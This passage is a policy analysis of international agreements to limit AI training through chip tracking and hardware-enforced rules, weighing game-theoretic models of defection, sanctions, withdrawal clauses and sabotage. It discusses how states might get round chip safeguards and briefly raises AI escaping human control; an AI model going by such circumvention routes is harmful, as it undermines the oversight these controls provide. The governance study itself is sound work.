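Even the strictest version of the Act would only provide notice, because a chip would keep computing for whoever had it after its tracker stopped reporting. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 sales to China. If each were as fast as an H100, that many chips could finish the 5 × 10²⁶ run in about 17 days, with or without working trackers.

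China objects even to tracking. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing has reason to exaggerate the danger, since it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. But any mechanism that could stop a chip after an open breakout would also let foreign governments stop it at other times, and a buyer who already distrusts a location check is unlikely to accept an expiring licence that only Washington can renew.

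## Is an agreement more stable when chips report breaches or when they block them?

A treaty could require several governments to sign each licence renewal, so that Washington alone would not control it. Its members would still have to choose between a verification-based agreement, in which the chips only report breaches, and a ruleset-based one, in which they block forbidden work under rules that no single state can change. Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable because rivals could respond to a breach at once, though blocking sounds safer if the worry is that a state might leave.

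They reach this view partly through a small model of two rival states. The model covers covert cheating, so it needs some changes to describe a state that openly leaves the agreement.

### What a state gains by defecting first

Each state either keeps to the agreement or defects. Once a defection comes to light, both states race to build the most powerful AI. One of them wins, unless a catastrophe ruins both. The model has four quantities:

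- U(C) is the value of an agreement that both states keep. Aarne and Petrie set it at 1 and measure everything else against it.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. A U(W) of 1.5 means that a state values dominance one and a half times as much as the present balance of power.
- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in catastrophe, such as a war between the great powers or a loss of control over AI.
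- P(W|D) is the probability that a state wins the race, if no catastrophe happens, given that it defected first. It rises the longer the rival takes to notice.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Defecting first is therefore worth

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D)

and the agreement holds as long as this is less than 1. If U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, defecting is worth 1.35 × P(W|D), so P(W|D) has to stay below 0.74. A state would need to put its chances of winning at nearly three to one before defecting made sense. Aarne and Petrie think that chips which report breaches quickly would make such good odds very unlikely.

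Both input values are judgements. Aarne and Petrie base P(doom) on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent saw at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They double that figure because the survey also covered futures in which states cooperate, and because a race could cause smaller catastrophes. They reason that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, and near 1 for a state that mainly wanted to keep what it had.

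With P(doom) at 0.1, an even chance of winning is worth more to a state than the agreement once U(W) passes 2.2. The agreement would therefore fail for most values of U(W) between 2 and 10, even if the rival noticed every breach immediately.

Aarne and Petrie also give the wrong threshold for the P(doom) above which cooperation is stable whatever the value of P(W|D). They put it at 1 ÷ U(W). But P(W|D) can be at most 1, so their own inequality guarantees stability only when U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) is less than 1, which means that P(doom) must be greater than 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). The two formulas agree when U(W) is 2. Below that, their threshold is too high. For a U(W) of 1.5, they put it at two thirds when it should be one third. Above 2, their threshold is too low, so they would call some unstable agreements safe. If U(W) is 4, their threshold is 0.25 and the correct one is 0.75. At a P(doom) of 0.3,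 any state with more than a 36% chance of winning would then do better by defecting.

The slip doesn't affect the 0.74 figure. Aarne and Petrie also doubt that any agreement is safe whatever the odds, because a state sure to win could slow down and use part of its lead to make its AI safer.

### When the exit is open

Aarne and Petrie define defection as a covert violation, which gives the cheat time to build a lead before its rival notices. A state that announces its exit gives up that time. If the chips only report breaches, the rival can abandon the limits the same day, so P(W|D) should be close to 0.5 for two evenly matched states. In the table, only 0.74 and 0.70 are Aarne and Petrie's figures, and the others come from putting new values into their formula.

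| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) | Value of the agreement | Agreement holds if P(W\|D) is below | Value of an even race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 1.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

With the original values, a state loses by leaving openly, because it gives up an agreement worth 1 for an even race worth 0.68. But if U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.05, an even race is worth almost as much as the agreement, and a 53% chance of winning is enough to tempt a state to leave. It could get that small advantage by preparing a training run before announcing its exit, or by leaving when the rival government was likely to spend weeks deciding how to respond.

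The state in the last row is unhappy with the agreement itself. It values the agreement at 0.6, perhaps because the terms froze it in second place, so it would rather race even without a head start. Faster reporting can't help, because the state would leave even if its rival reacted instantly. It would stay only if it thought the race more dangerous, with a P(doom) above 0.2.

A state with a big lead may not want to join. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.08 to it, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions. The two states seem to have plenty of room to bargain, since together they get 2 from the agreement but 1.35 from the race, and racing is worth only 0.27 to the lagging state.

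This assumes that one state can give the other something without making the agreement much worse for itself. Friedman doubts this in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a blog post on a proposed deal between the United States and China. The proposal would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which Friedman argues are the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. If Friedman is right, at least one side will probably value the agreement at well below 1.

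### Leaving because the other side might

A state might leave an agreement because it expects to gain or because it fears that its rival is about to leave. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the state that leaves second gets U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × (1 − P(W|D)). U(W) and P(doom) affect the payoff for leaving first in the same way, so a state that is certain its rival will leave does better to leave first whenever P(W|D) is above 0.5, however likely a catastrophe is.

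Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds the same cancellation in a more elaborate model of a race between two players. A catastrophe would hurt the player who waits as much as the one who deploys a dangerous AI, so its size doesn't affect a player's choice between waiting and deploying. Tan concludes that fear of a shared disaster doesn't stop a race that is already under way. Aarne and Petrie describe two states that have not yet started racing, and the risk gives those states a good reason not to start. Together, the two results mean that the danger of a race keeps states in an agreement only while each expects the other to stay. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt.

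The same formula shows how much suspicion it takes to break an agreement. Suppose U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, and a state must decide whether to leave now or stay and risk its rival leaving first.

| Winning chance of whoever leaves first | Value of leaving first | Value of leaving second | Suspicion that makes leaving the better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.68 | None is enough |
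| 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 41% |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 9% |

All four rows pass Aarne and Petrie's test, because the chance of winning is below 0.74. But in the last row, a state should leave if it thinks its rival has a one in ten chance of leaving. A single alarming intelligence report could convince it of that. When the chance of winning is 0.55, the state would need to think its rival more likely than not to leave. So the quicker a state can respond to its rival's exit, the less it has to worry about rumours.

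Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They model two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Moving ahead of safety research risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. If the risk is low, the firms race no matter how short the delay is. If the risk is high, they can hold back no matter how long the delay is. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint lasts only if the delay stays below a limit, because a longer delay lets a firm build a lead that its rival can't undo.

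That limit depends strongly on the risk. With the illustrative profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, and a constant danger once capabilities are ahead of safety, their formulas allow restraint if disaster strikes at a rate of at least 0.5 per unit of time. The longest tolerable delay is about 0.2 units at a rate of 0.7 and 0.6 units at a rate of 0.9. The tolerable delay thus triples while the danger rises by less than a third, though the units don't correspond to months or years. Quick reporting therefore matters most when governments take the risk seriously but not very seriously. It makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because Fudenberg and Koh show that both firms racing is an equilibrium for any delay.

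Tan is less optimistic about monitoring. It helps early in a race, because a leader who can see that its rival is far behind has time to be careful. Later, monitoring can show a lagging state that its rival is about to win, and the lagging state may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat. Tan proposes adding a promise to share the winnings. In Aarne and Petrie's model, splitting a prize of 1.5 equally would make defecting worth 0.68 whatever the chance of winning. But the winner might have just broken one agreement, and the loser would have to trust it to keep another.

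### Unused computing power and sudden collapse

Under a reporting agreement, both states can race at once because both own many chips that only a promise restrains. This is the agreement's advantage but also its main danger, which Aarne and Petrie call a "compute overhang". If the agreement collapsed, the race could be faster and more dangerous than if there had never been an agreement, since each state would have months or years of forbidden work waiting to be done.

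Aarne and Petrie point out that an agreement may be more stable if its collapse would be more dangerous, because states have more to fear. If P(doom), the chance that a collapse leads to catastrophe, rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the limit on P(W|D) would rise from 0.74 to 0.95. But catastrophe could still become more likely overall. If the greater danger halved the chance of collapse from 10% to 5%, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 1% to 1.5%.

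Chips that block forbidden work don't leave this computing power available. A state that wanted to leave the agreement would have to defeat the hardware or make new chips without the rules. A state with its own chip factories could make new chips, but only gradually, so the others would have time to react. Aarne and Petrie noted in 2025 that no state could then make frontier chips entirely on its own.

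### The state that finds a way round

The main danger of a ruleset-based agreement is that only one state escapes from it. Suppose a state has secretly found a flaw that frees every chip it owns, and uses it on the night it announces its exit. Its rival knows immediately but can't do much, because the rules still restrict its own chips. If the rival needed 60 days to find a flaw of its own, the first state could finish about four 15-day runs in that time if it had a million chips.

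The way updates are signed could make this worse. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every approver must sign each change to the rules, which protects each state from rules aimed against it. But an approver that has escaped can refuse to sign when the others want to loosen their own rules. Without a further safeguard, it could also refuse to sign renewals, which would lock the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie worry that this possibility alone could make ruleset-based agreements unacceptable to major states.

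One proposal is to let a majority of approvers, or even a single one, extend the life of the current firmware. That would keep the chips running under the old rules, but it would also create new ways to cheat. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to a stricter update and secretly extend the looser version in some of its own data centres. If an extension needed a majority and there were only three approvers, two of them could threaten to shut down the third's chips. A state could also cheat without signing anything, by waiting to install a stricter update until the others had.

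The members could let a large majority change the rules, so that if one state left, the others could free their own chips without its consent. This works best with many members, because if there are only two blocs, neither can form a majority without the other. Each bloc could hold a signed release for use in an emergency, but then either could leave whenever it liked, much as in a reporting agreement. A majority that can loosen the rules can also tighten them against one member, so major states would probably insist on a veto.

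A state's gain from leaving therefore depends on how it leaves and whether its rivals can free their chips. The values of P(W|D) in this table are rough judgements for two evenly matched states.

| How the state leaves | Chips report | Chips block |
|---|---|---|
| Openly, without preparation | About 0.5, because both can race at once | Below 0.5 if the others can free their own chips, and about 0.5 if nobody can |
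| Openly, after secretly finding a way round the rules | About 0.5, because there are no rules to get round | Well above 0.5 while the others' chips stay locked |
| Secretly | Higher the longer the cheating stays hidden | Higher still, because the others must free their chips after they find out |

Aarne and Petrie's preference for reporting makes sense if states are likely to prepare before they leave. But blocking is better against a government that leaves on impulse, for instance after a change of leader. If P(W|D) were 0.3, because the other states could free their chips and it couldn't, leaving would be worth only 0.41, less than the 0.6 that even the dissatisfied state assigned to the agreement.

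### If a few hours were enough

Aarne and Petrie concede one case in which blocking would be more stable. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules on a large scale for a short time, its rivals could break them too, but too late to matter. A reporting agreement would then be unstable and dangerous. They think that with nearly immediate reporting, the state would have to gain this advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

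For most states, compute breakout would take much longer than Aarne and Petrie's figure of hours, unless they already have a model that could do decisive damage. For reporting to be enough, governments would also have to respond within those hours. A rival that took a month to decide would be vulnerable to anything the breaching state could do in that time. So the case for blocking gets stronger as existing models become more dangerous, and it is already stronger for slow governments than the figure of hours implies.

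The members could combine the two designs. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips might refuse to train especially dangerous kinds of model, while states would share the results of safety tests on other powerful models. This would also spare engineers from writing rules for everything, since a chip can count operations but often can't tell whether someone will misuse the results. The combination would still expose the members to one-sided escape, but only from the rules that the chips enforced.

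### Is losing as bad as a catastrophe?

Aarne and Petrie count defeat by a rival as equal to a catastrophe, and they admit that this is unrealistic, because a state would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI. If losing is worth L instead of 0, defecting first is worth

(1 − P(doom)) × (P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × L)

With the original values and an L of 0.5, the limit on P(W|D) falls from 0.74 to 0.61. A state would not leave openly for an even race, because that would be worth 0.9, less than staying in the agreement. But if U(W) is 2 and P(doom) is 0.05, the same L lowers the limit from 0.53 to 0.37, and a state would leave even if its rival followed at once. States that don't much fear defeat are therefore harder to keep in an agreement.

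The opposite correction is to count a catastrophe as worse than defeat. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), does this in a model of two states that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. In Aarne and Petrie's formula, giving a catastrophe a value of −1.5 instead of 0 would raise the limit from 0.74 to 0.85. Below −3.5, defecting would not be worthwhile whatever the chance of winning.

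*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes a much gloomier view, treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, on the argument that states fear defeat now and misaligned AI only later. The formula has no term for catastrophe, so no level of risk could make restraint worthwhile. It may still describe how some governments think. A state with a U(W) of 3 and a P(doom) of 0.02 would want to leave an agreement if it had more than a 34% chance of winning. Chips that report breaches would not keep it in the agreement, but chips that blocked its exit while leaving its rivals free might.

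### More than two states, and small breaches

Aarne and Petrie assume two players, as do Roussel and colleagues, who argue that computing power and talent are concentrated enough to justify this assumption. With three evenly matched states, each has a one in three chance of winning an even race, so leaving is worth less to each of them (0.45 instead of 0.68 at the original values). But a larger agreement also has more members that might leave for reasons of their own. If each member had an independent 10% chance of doing so, an agreement between two states would lose at least one member 19% of the time, and one among five would do so 41% of the time.

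The model also assumes that the rival follows as soon as it notices a defection, but Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which it would not. If the leading state fears a catastrophe and is confident of winning anyway, it pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. In a reporting agreement, the lagging state could leave without facing the response meant to deter it. Chips that blocked forbidden training would hold it back even if the leader did nothing.

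Aarne and Petrie's model treats every breach as complete, so the agreement collapses as soon as one state detects any violation. Real breaches vary in severity, from refusing a single inspection, to researching ways round the hardware, to training a forbidden model in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie think members could recover from a small violation if the offender temporarily accepted more intrusive inspections, though finding one hidden data centre would make members wonder how many others there were. They doubt that including partial breaches would overturn their main result.

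Blocking could make an agreement more stable against small breaches than reporting would. A state whose chips only report could break the agreement in small steps, as Iran did with the nuclear deal after 2019. It might stop reports from a few data centres one month and a few more the next, and each time its rivals would have to decide whether to give up the whole agreement over a small breach. If the chips enforced a limit on training, the limit would hold without anyone having to make that decision.

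## What can other states do once a breach is in the open?

If chips only report a breach instead of enforcing the limit themselves, other governments must decide how to respond, and they may do nothing. Fred Iklé argued in *After Detection – What?* (1961) that even a very good inspection system won't deter a state that expects no serious response. Iklé, a strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, was writing while Americans argued about how to detect Soviet cheating on a nuclear test ban. He wanted them to study how a violator might "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" as closely as how it might hide its cheating.

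The deterrence condition can include the chance, r, that other states respond at all. A state that breaks out openly expects to lose r × C, where C is the cost of a full response, so deterrence requires r × C to be greater than k × G, the gain the state keeps. If it keeps a gain of 10 and a full response would cost it 40, r has to be above 0.25. If it sees only a one in five chance of a response, it expects to lose 8 and come out 2 ahead, even though everyone knows what it has done.

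### Why the injured side may look away

Ikle (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, an earlier study for RAND, divided the possible consequences of a detected violation into world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, military measures to restore the situation that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go further. He was pessimistic about most of them, for reasons that Brad Roberts (2001) summarises in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*. The injured government may not want to risk its larger plans over a breach that has already happened. Adverse world opinion fades quickly, and a violator can exploit the weaknesses of international organisations. A strong response also requires the injured country to spend more on defence and risk a faster arms race.

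These reasons apply even when nobody doubts the facts. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) covers four cases in which nobody now disputes the violations. Germany secretly evaded the military limits of the Versailles Treaty during the 1920s, while Britain and France disagreed about how strictly to enforce them. When Hitler openly disavowed the limits in 1935, they only protested. The next two cases ended with the invasion of Iraq and a nuclear-armed North Korea.

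Only the fourth case ended peacefully. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, 700 km from the nearest border. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed such early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards. According to Koch and colleagues, the Soviet leaders had expected the United States to find the radar and react mildly. The United States instead demanded for six years that they dismantle it, and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989.

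Koch and colleagues think unequal stakes may matter most. In the other three cases, the violator generally cared more about breaking the rules than others cared about enforcing them. They concede that their sample is skewed because it includes only agreements that somebody violated, so it can't show how often fear of a response stops states from cheating.

A state that left a chip agreement to build superintelligence would have a great deal at stake. So would its rivals, if they believed it could succeed, but they would have to act on a forecast. Other countries might care less. Roberts observed that Middle Eastern members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's breach, and East Asian members little interest in Iraq's. Many governments could take as little interest in a race between Washington and Beijing, unless they thought the winner's AI might escape control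 and harm them too.

### Which responses are fast enough?

The table compares the main responses with two runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, one on a million H100s and one on 100,000. It assumes that the state can use its chips freely until a response takes effect, and that governments agree on the response immediately.

| Response | Earliest effect | 15-day run | 146-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the breach | Same day, if chips only report | Continues while rivals start their own | Continues while rivals start their own |
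| Sanctions on the Iran agreement's timetable | 30 days | Already finished | One fifth complete |
| Ending supplies of chips and parts | Same day, but the effect builds over years | Hardly affected | Slightly slower |
| Refusing to renew a one-month licence | Up to 30 days | Already finished | Stops at one fifth |
| Sabotage or attack | Hours or days, if prepared | May stop | May stop |

Matching the breach is the quickest response that doesn't involve force, and the prospect of it can make an agreement more stable. But Iklé would have called it a restorative measure, because it only puts the injured side back where it would have been without the agreement. He summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", so matching deters only a state that prefers the agreement to a race.

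Iklé expected punitive measures to deter better, because the violator would fear ending up worse off than if there had never been an agreement. Against a state that left a chip agreement, rivals might build far more computing power than they had before, or pool their models and chips with allies. This would take months or years and make the race more dangerous for the states doing the punishing, so a violator could reasonably doubt that they would go through with it.

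### Sanctions that return by themselves

Sanctions usually need a collective decision, which the violator's friends can block. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran agreement tried to get round this with a clause known as snapback, which the Security Council adopted in Resolution 2231. Any participant in the agreement could notify the Council of a serious breach. Unless the Council then passed a resolution within 30 days to keep the old UN sanctions lifted, they returned automatically. Any permanent member could therefore bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no other member could veto their return.

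Britain, France and Germany invoked the snapback clause on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the Council's fifteen votes, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time. The clause worked as designed, restoring sanctions without a majority vote, but it still depended on a government deciding to use it. The three governments waited more than six years after Iran first exceeded the limits, until about seven weeks before the clause was due to expire.

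States also disputed who could trigger snapback, the restoration of UN sanctions on Iran. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear agreement, but most of the Security Council denied that it still had the right. Russia and China later rejected the European notice and said they would not recognise the restored sanctions. Those sanctions did not get inspectors back into Iran's bombed plants.

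Members of a chip agreement could copy the clause with a shorter deadline, perhaps three days, and specify whether a state that has left can still use it. Even then, sanctions would make the violator poorer over months, too slowly to stop a run that takes two weeks. They are more useful as a threat. According to Roberts, Robert Gallucci, who negotiated for the United States in the first North Korean crisis, said sanctions helped move Pyongyang towards a deal. Iklé expected sanctions to influence cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and a government that leaves a treaty openly is probably not cautious.

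### Cutting off chips, parts and licences

Suppliers can stop selling chips without waiting for the Security Council. MIRI's plans for dealing with states outside its proposed agreement rely on this. MIRI argues that chips break down with use and become obsolete with age, so a state's useful stock will shrink if it cannot buy new ones.

MIRI doesn't estimate how fast chips would fail. While training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s in 2024, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Faults in the chips or their memory caused a little over half of them. If every such fault had ruined a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. Technicians can clear many of these faults, so the real loss was probably lower, but a state without spare parts or the manufacturer's help might lose chips faster than Meta did.

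The table shows how a million H100s would fare over three years without replacements, at the 9% rate and at a much more pessimistic 30%. In the last column, the operations needed for the same capability fall by a factor of three each year, the trend Scher and colleagues cite.

| Chips lost each year | Chips left after three years | Time for the run, same algorithms | Time for the run, improving algorithms |
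|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 754,000 | 19 days | 17 hours |
| 30% | 343,000 | 43 days | 38 hours |

Even at the higher rate, a state would lose only about 1.5% of its chips during a 15-day run. Over several years, the state could more than make up for the wear if it kept improving its algorithms.

An old chip calculates about as fast as it did when it was new, but it becomes obsolete as rivals buy better ones. If rivals' largest training runs grew fivefold a year, then after two years a million H100s would need a full year to match one, even if none had failed. Cutting off supplies therefore hurts a state that wants to keep up in a race, but it is much less useful for stopping a state from reaching a fixed level of dangerous capability.

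The effect also depends on which state leaves. MIRI points out that American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced machines for etching them. A coalition of the United States, China and their allies could cut off almost any other state's chip supply. If the United States left, China could withhold some raw materials but could hardly cut off the American chip supply.

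Refusing to renew operating licences has an advantage over the other responses because it happens by default. The licences expire even if governments are divided or tempted to look away, and a government that wants to overlook the breach has to sign a renewal. It might sign anyway, for instance to keep talks going for another month, and a short extension would be enough for a state with a million chips.

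Scher and colleagues mention licences that need several states' approval as one way to make withdrawal harder. The United States and China could also install killswitches in each other's chip clusters, or members could place important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left. A killswitch would work without waiting for a licence to expire, but a government could also use it in an unrelated crisis. Data centres abroad would leave the decision to a host country that might not want to take sides. Scher and colleagues left all these options out of their draft text and kept to what they call "minimal deterrence methods".

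### Sabotage and attack

Without an expiring licence or enforced rules, only sabotage or an attack could interrupt a 15-day run. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then escalate to attacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. In a more organised version, states would agree on the escalation steps in advance and keep their AI projects vulnerable enough for the threat to remain credible.

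Critics doubt that this would be stable. Outsiders may not be able to tell when ordinary AI development has become a bid for dominance. Engineers can repair a data centre or move the work elsewhere, and a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war. An open break reduces only the first of these problems, because the state has announced that it no longer accepts limits, although it may not say what it is training. The 2025 strikes on Iran are weak evidence of whether anyone would bomb a data centre in the United States or China.

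Governments would also feel pressure to attack within days, before the run finished. A strike could destroy an unfinished run if the breaching state had not copied its partial results to another site, but a finished model fits on a few hard drives, so destroying the chips would no longer remove it. When North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in 1993, diplomats had three months to change its mind. On a 15-day timetable, an attack would have come before the Security Council passed its resolution.

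Article XII of the draft by Scher and colleagues permits "Protective Actions" against anyone developing superintelligence. These can include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes, normally after sanctions and other pressure have failed. The attacker must explain publicly what it is targeting and when it will stop. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, but a state that had left the agreement would not have to keep that promise.

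Koch and colleagues concluded that the threat of force may have been the most effective inducement to comply in three of their four cases. But when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 for obstructing inspectors, the result was counterproductive, and the 2003 invasion ended the dispute at what Koch and colleagues call an enormous price.

### Making it harder to leave

After North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, European governments proposed that a state leaving the treaty should remain liable for earlier violations and lose the nuclear equipment it had obtained as a member. In Resolution 1887, adopted in September 2009, the Security Council affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before withdrawing, and promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. On equipment, the Council only encouraged exporters to make sales conditional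 on a right to demand the equipment back if the buyer withdrew from its safeguards agreement or violated it.

A supplier with such a right would still struggle to recover a reactor from a government that had expelled the inspectors. Chips are easier to ship, but a state that leaves in order to use them has no reason to return them. The right might be more useful abroad, where courts could order the return of chips that the departing state had placed in data centres or tried to resell.

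Scher and colleagues would impose stricter conditions on withdrawal. Article XV of their draft lets a member leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, the same ground as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the state must help the other members confirm that it will be unable to develop or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must also move its registered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to places that the agreement's Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. After leaving, it would still face Protective Actions if it worked towards superintelligence. *Article XV*, from a parallel treaty draft on the website If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same terms.

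A year's notice of withdrawal has a precedent in the Outer Space Treaty, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up equipment goes beyond the withdrawal rules they found in earlier treaties. They intend this duty to reduce the chance that an attack on the departing state becomes necessary.

The article could expose a state that gave notice of leaving and then stalled. If that state missed the first date for handing over its chips, the other members would have a clear breach to respond to, possibly months before its year was up. One objection is that a state leaving to race would ignore the article. The rule would work best on the states that least needed it, because a state that obeyed would lack the chips it needed to be dangerous.

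The article is also harsh on a state with a genuine grievance. A member that wanted to leave because it had discovered a rival cheating would have to disable its own chips first, while the rival kept its hidden ones. The member would be safer leaving without notice, so the article could encourage the abrupt exits it is meant to prevent.

Great powers might refuse to join on these terms. MIRI argues that staying out would also have drawbacks, because outsiders would lose access to chips and risk sabotage, while members could use the coalition's computing clusters for permitted work. That argument could persuade a smaller country, but it is less convincing for the United States and China, because there is no coalition until both have joined.

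According to MIRI's summary, both would also be the only initial members of the Executive Council, which decides by consensus. If either gave notice of withdrawal, it could presumably veto the Council's plans for its chips until the notice expired. Scher and colleagues don't say how the Council would then work.

The claim to authority over former members can also be challenged. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty can't bind a non-member without its consent. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions that the UN Security Council imposed on North Korea in 2006, after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But those sanctions rested on the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution against themselves.

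### What evidence adds to the response

A state that openly leaves the agreement will probably accuse its rivals of breaking it first. Intact seals and an unbroken record of attestations from the rivals' chips would help refute that accusation, so this evidence may matter more in the dispute than evidence from the departing state's own chips.

Other countries also have to believe the evidence. Iklé thought it had to strike the public as "authoritative and impartial". Roberts describes how the Reagan administration lost credibility with allies when it couldn't persuade them of its "yellow rain" allegations that the Soviet Union and its proxies had used toxic weapons. He adds that allies may find it easier to argue about evidence than to join in punishment. Attestations leave less to argue about because any government can check them without trusting American or Chinese intelligence, as long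 as the chips' secret keys are safe.

Evidence of tampering can also trigger responses agreed in advance. Koch and colleagues advise governments to work out likely violations and their responses beforehand, and not to draw red lines that they aren't prepared to enforce. Tampering is easier to agree on than whether a training run is dangerous, because a seal is usually either intact or broken, and an attestation either arrives or doesn't. Members could agree, for example, that sanctions return if more than 1% of a state's chips stop reporting for two days and it refuses to let inspectors see them. This would make it harder for a state to leave the agreement in small steps, each too minor to punish.

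A dated record also helps other states apply the rule in Resolution 1887 that a state remains liable for violations committed before it withdrew. They need to show that the violations happened before then. If inspectors found altered chips in March and the state gave notice in May, it could not claim that it altered them when it was no longer bound. Early detection also gives other states more time. If 100,000 chips stop reporting at the start of a run, a verifier with continuous attestation could have almost all of the 146 days to respond. One that relied on monthly inspections might have only about 116 days left, and could miss a 15-day run entirely.

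### When the alarm is wrong

A fast response is dangerous if the evidence behind it is mistaken. Suppose that inspectors check every suspicious chip twice, so that each inspection has only a 1% chance of falsely accusing an honest state. If they inspect monthly for ten years and any accusation triggers the response, an honest state has a 70% chance of facing it at least once. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% per inspection would still leave an 11% chance. That might be tolerable for a brief halt in chip deliveries, but hardly for a missile strike.

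Nuclear planners faced a similar problem. A passage on Cold War missiles on the blog Isegoria warns that a force able to react within fifteen minutes may deter well but "poses an awful choice" when the warning is uncertain. Missiles that can survive an attack reduce the need to launch quickly, which partly makes up for a short warning. Chips that block forbidden work similarly reduce the need for a quick response under an AI agreement, because governments that know a run can't start for months have time to find out why a seal is broken.

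Iraq showed what can happen when the evidence stays ambiguous. After the 1991 Gulf War, it destroyed most of its undeclared weapons without letting inspectors verify the destruction. Inspectors later couldn't confirm that the weapons were gone, and American and British leaders took the gaps in the evidence as a sign that Iraq still had large stocks. They invaded in 2003 and found that virtually all of the weapons had been gone for years. Iraq had, however, broken the access rules by obstructing inspections. A state that scrapped thousands of broken chips without witnesses could end up in a similar position, which is a good reason for the draft's rule that members must destroy chips under supervision.

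An automatic response also lets outsiders cause trouble. If a broken seal were enough to stop a country's licences, an angry technician, a third state's agents or a rival that wanted the agreement to collapse could shut down the country's data centres by breaking seals.

Scher and colleagues try to leave time for an explanation. Under Article XI of their draft, a state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and answer it within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. A dishonest state with a million H100s could complete a third of its run during the five days. The members could limit this by automatically imposing reversible measures, such as suspending chip deliveries or ordering the suspect data centre to stop work until inspectors arrive. They could require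 a deliberate decision before anyone destroyed hardware or attacked a site. But a state that has left openly can ignore the order to stop work, and its rivals would still have only days to decide whether to attack.
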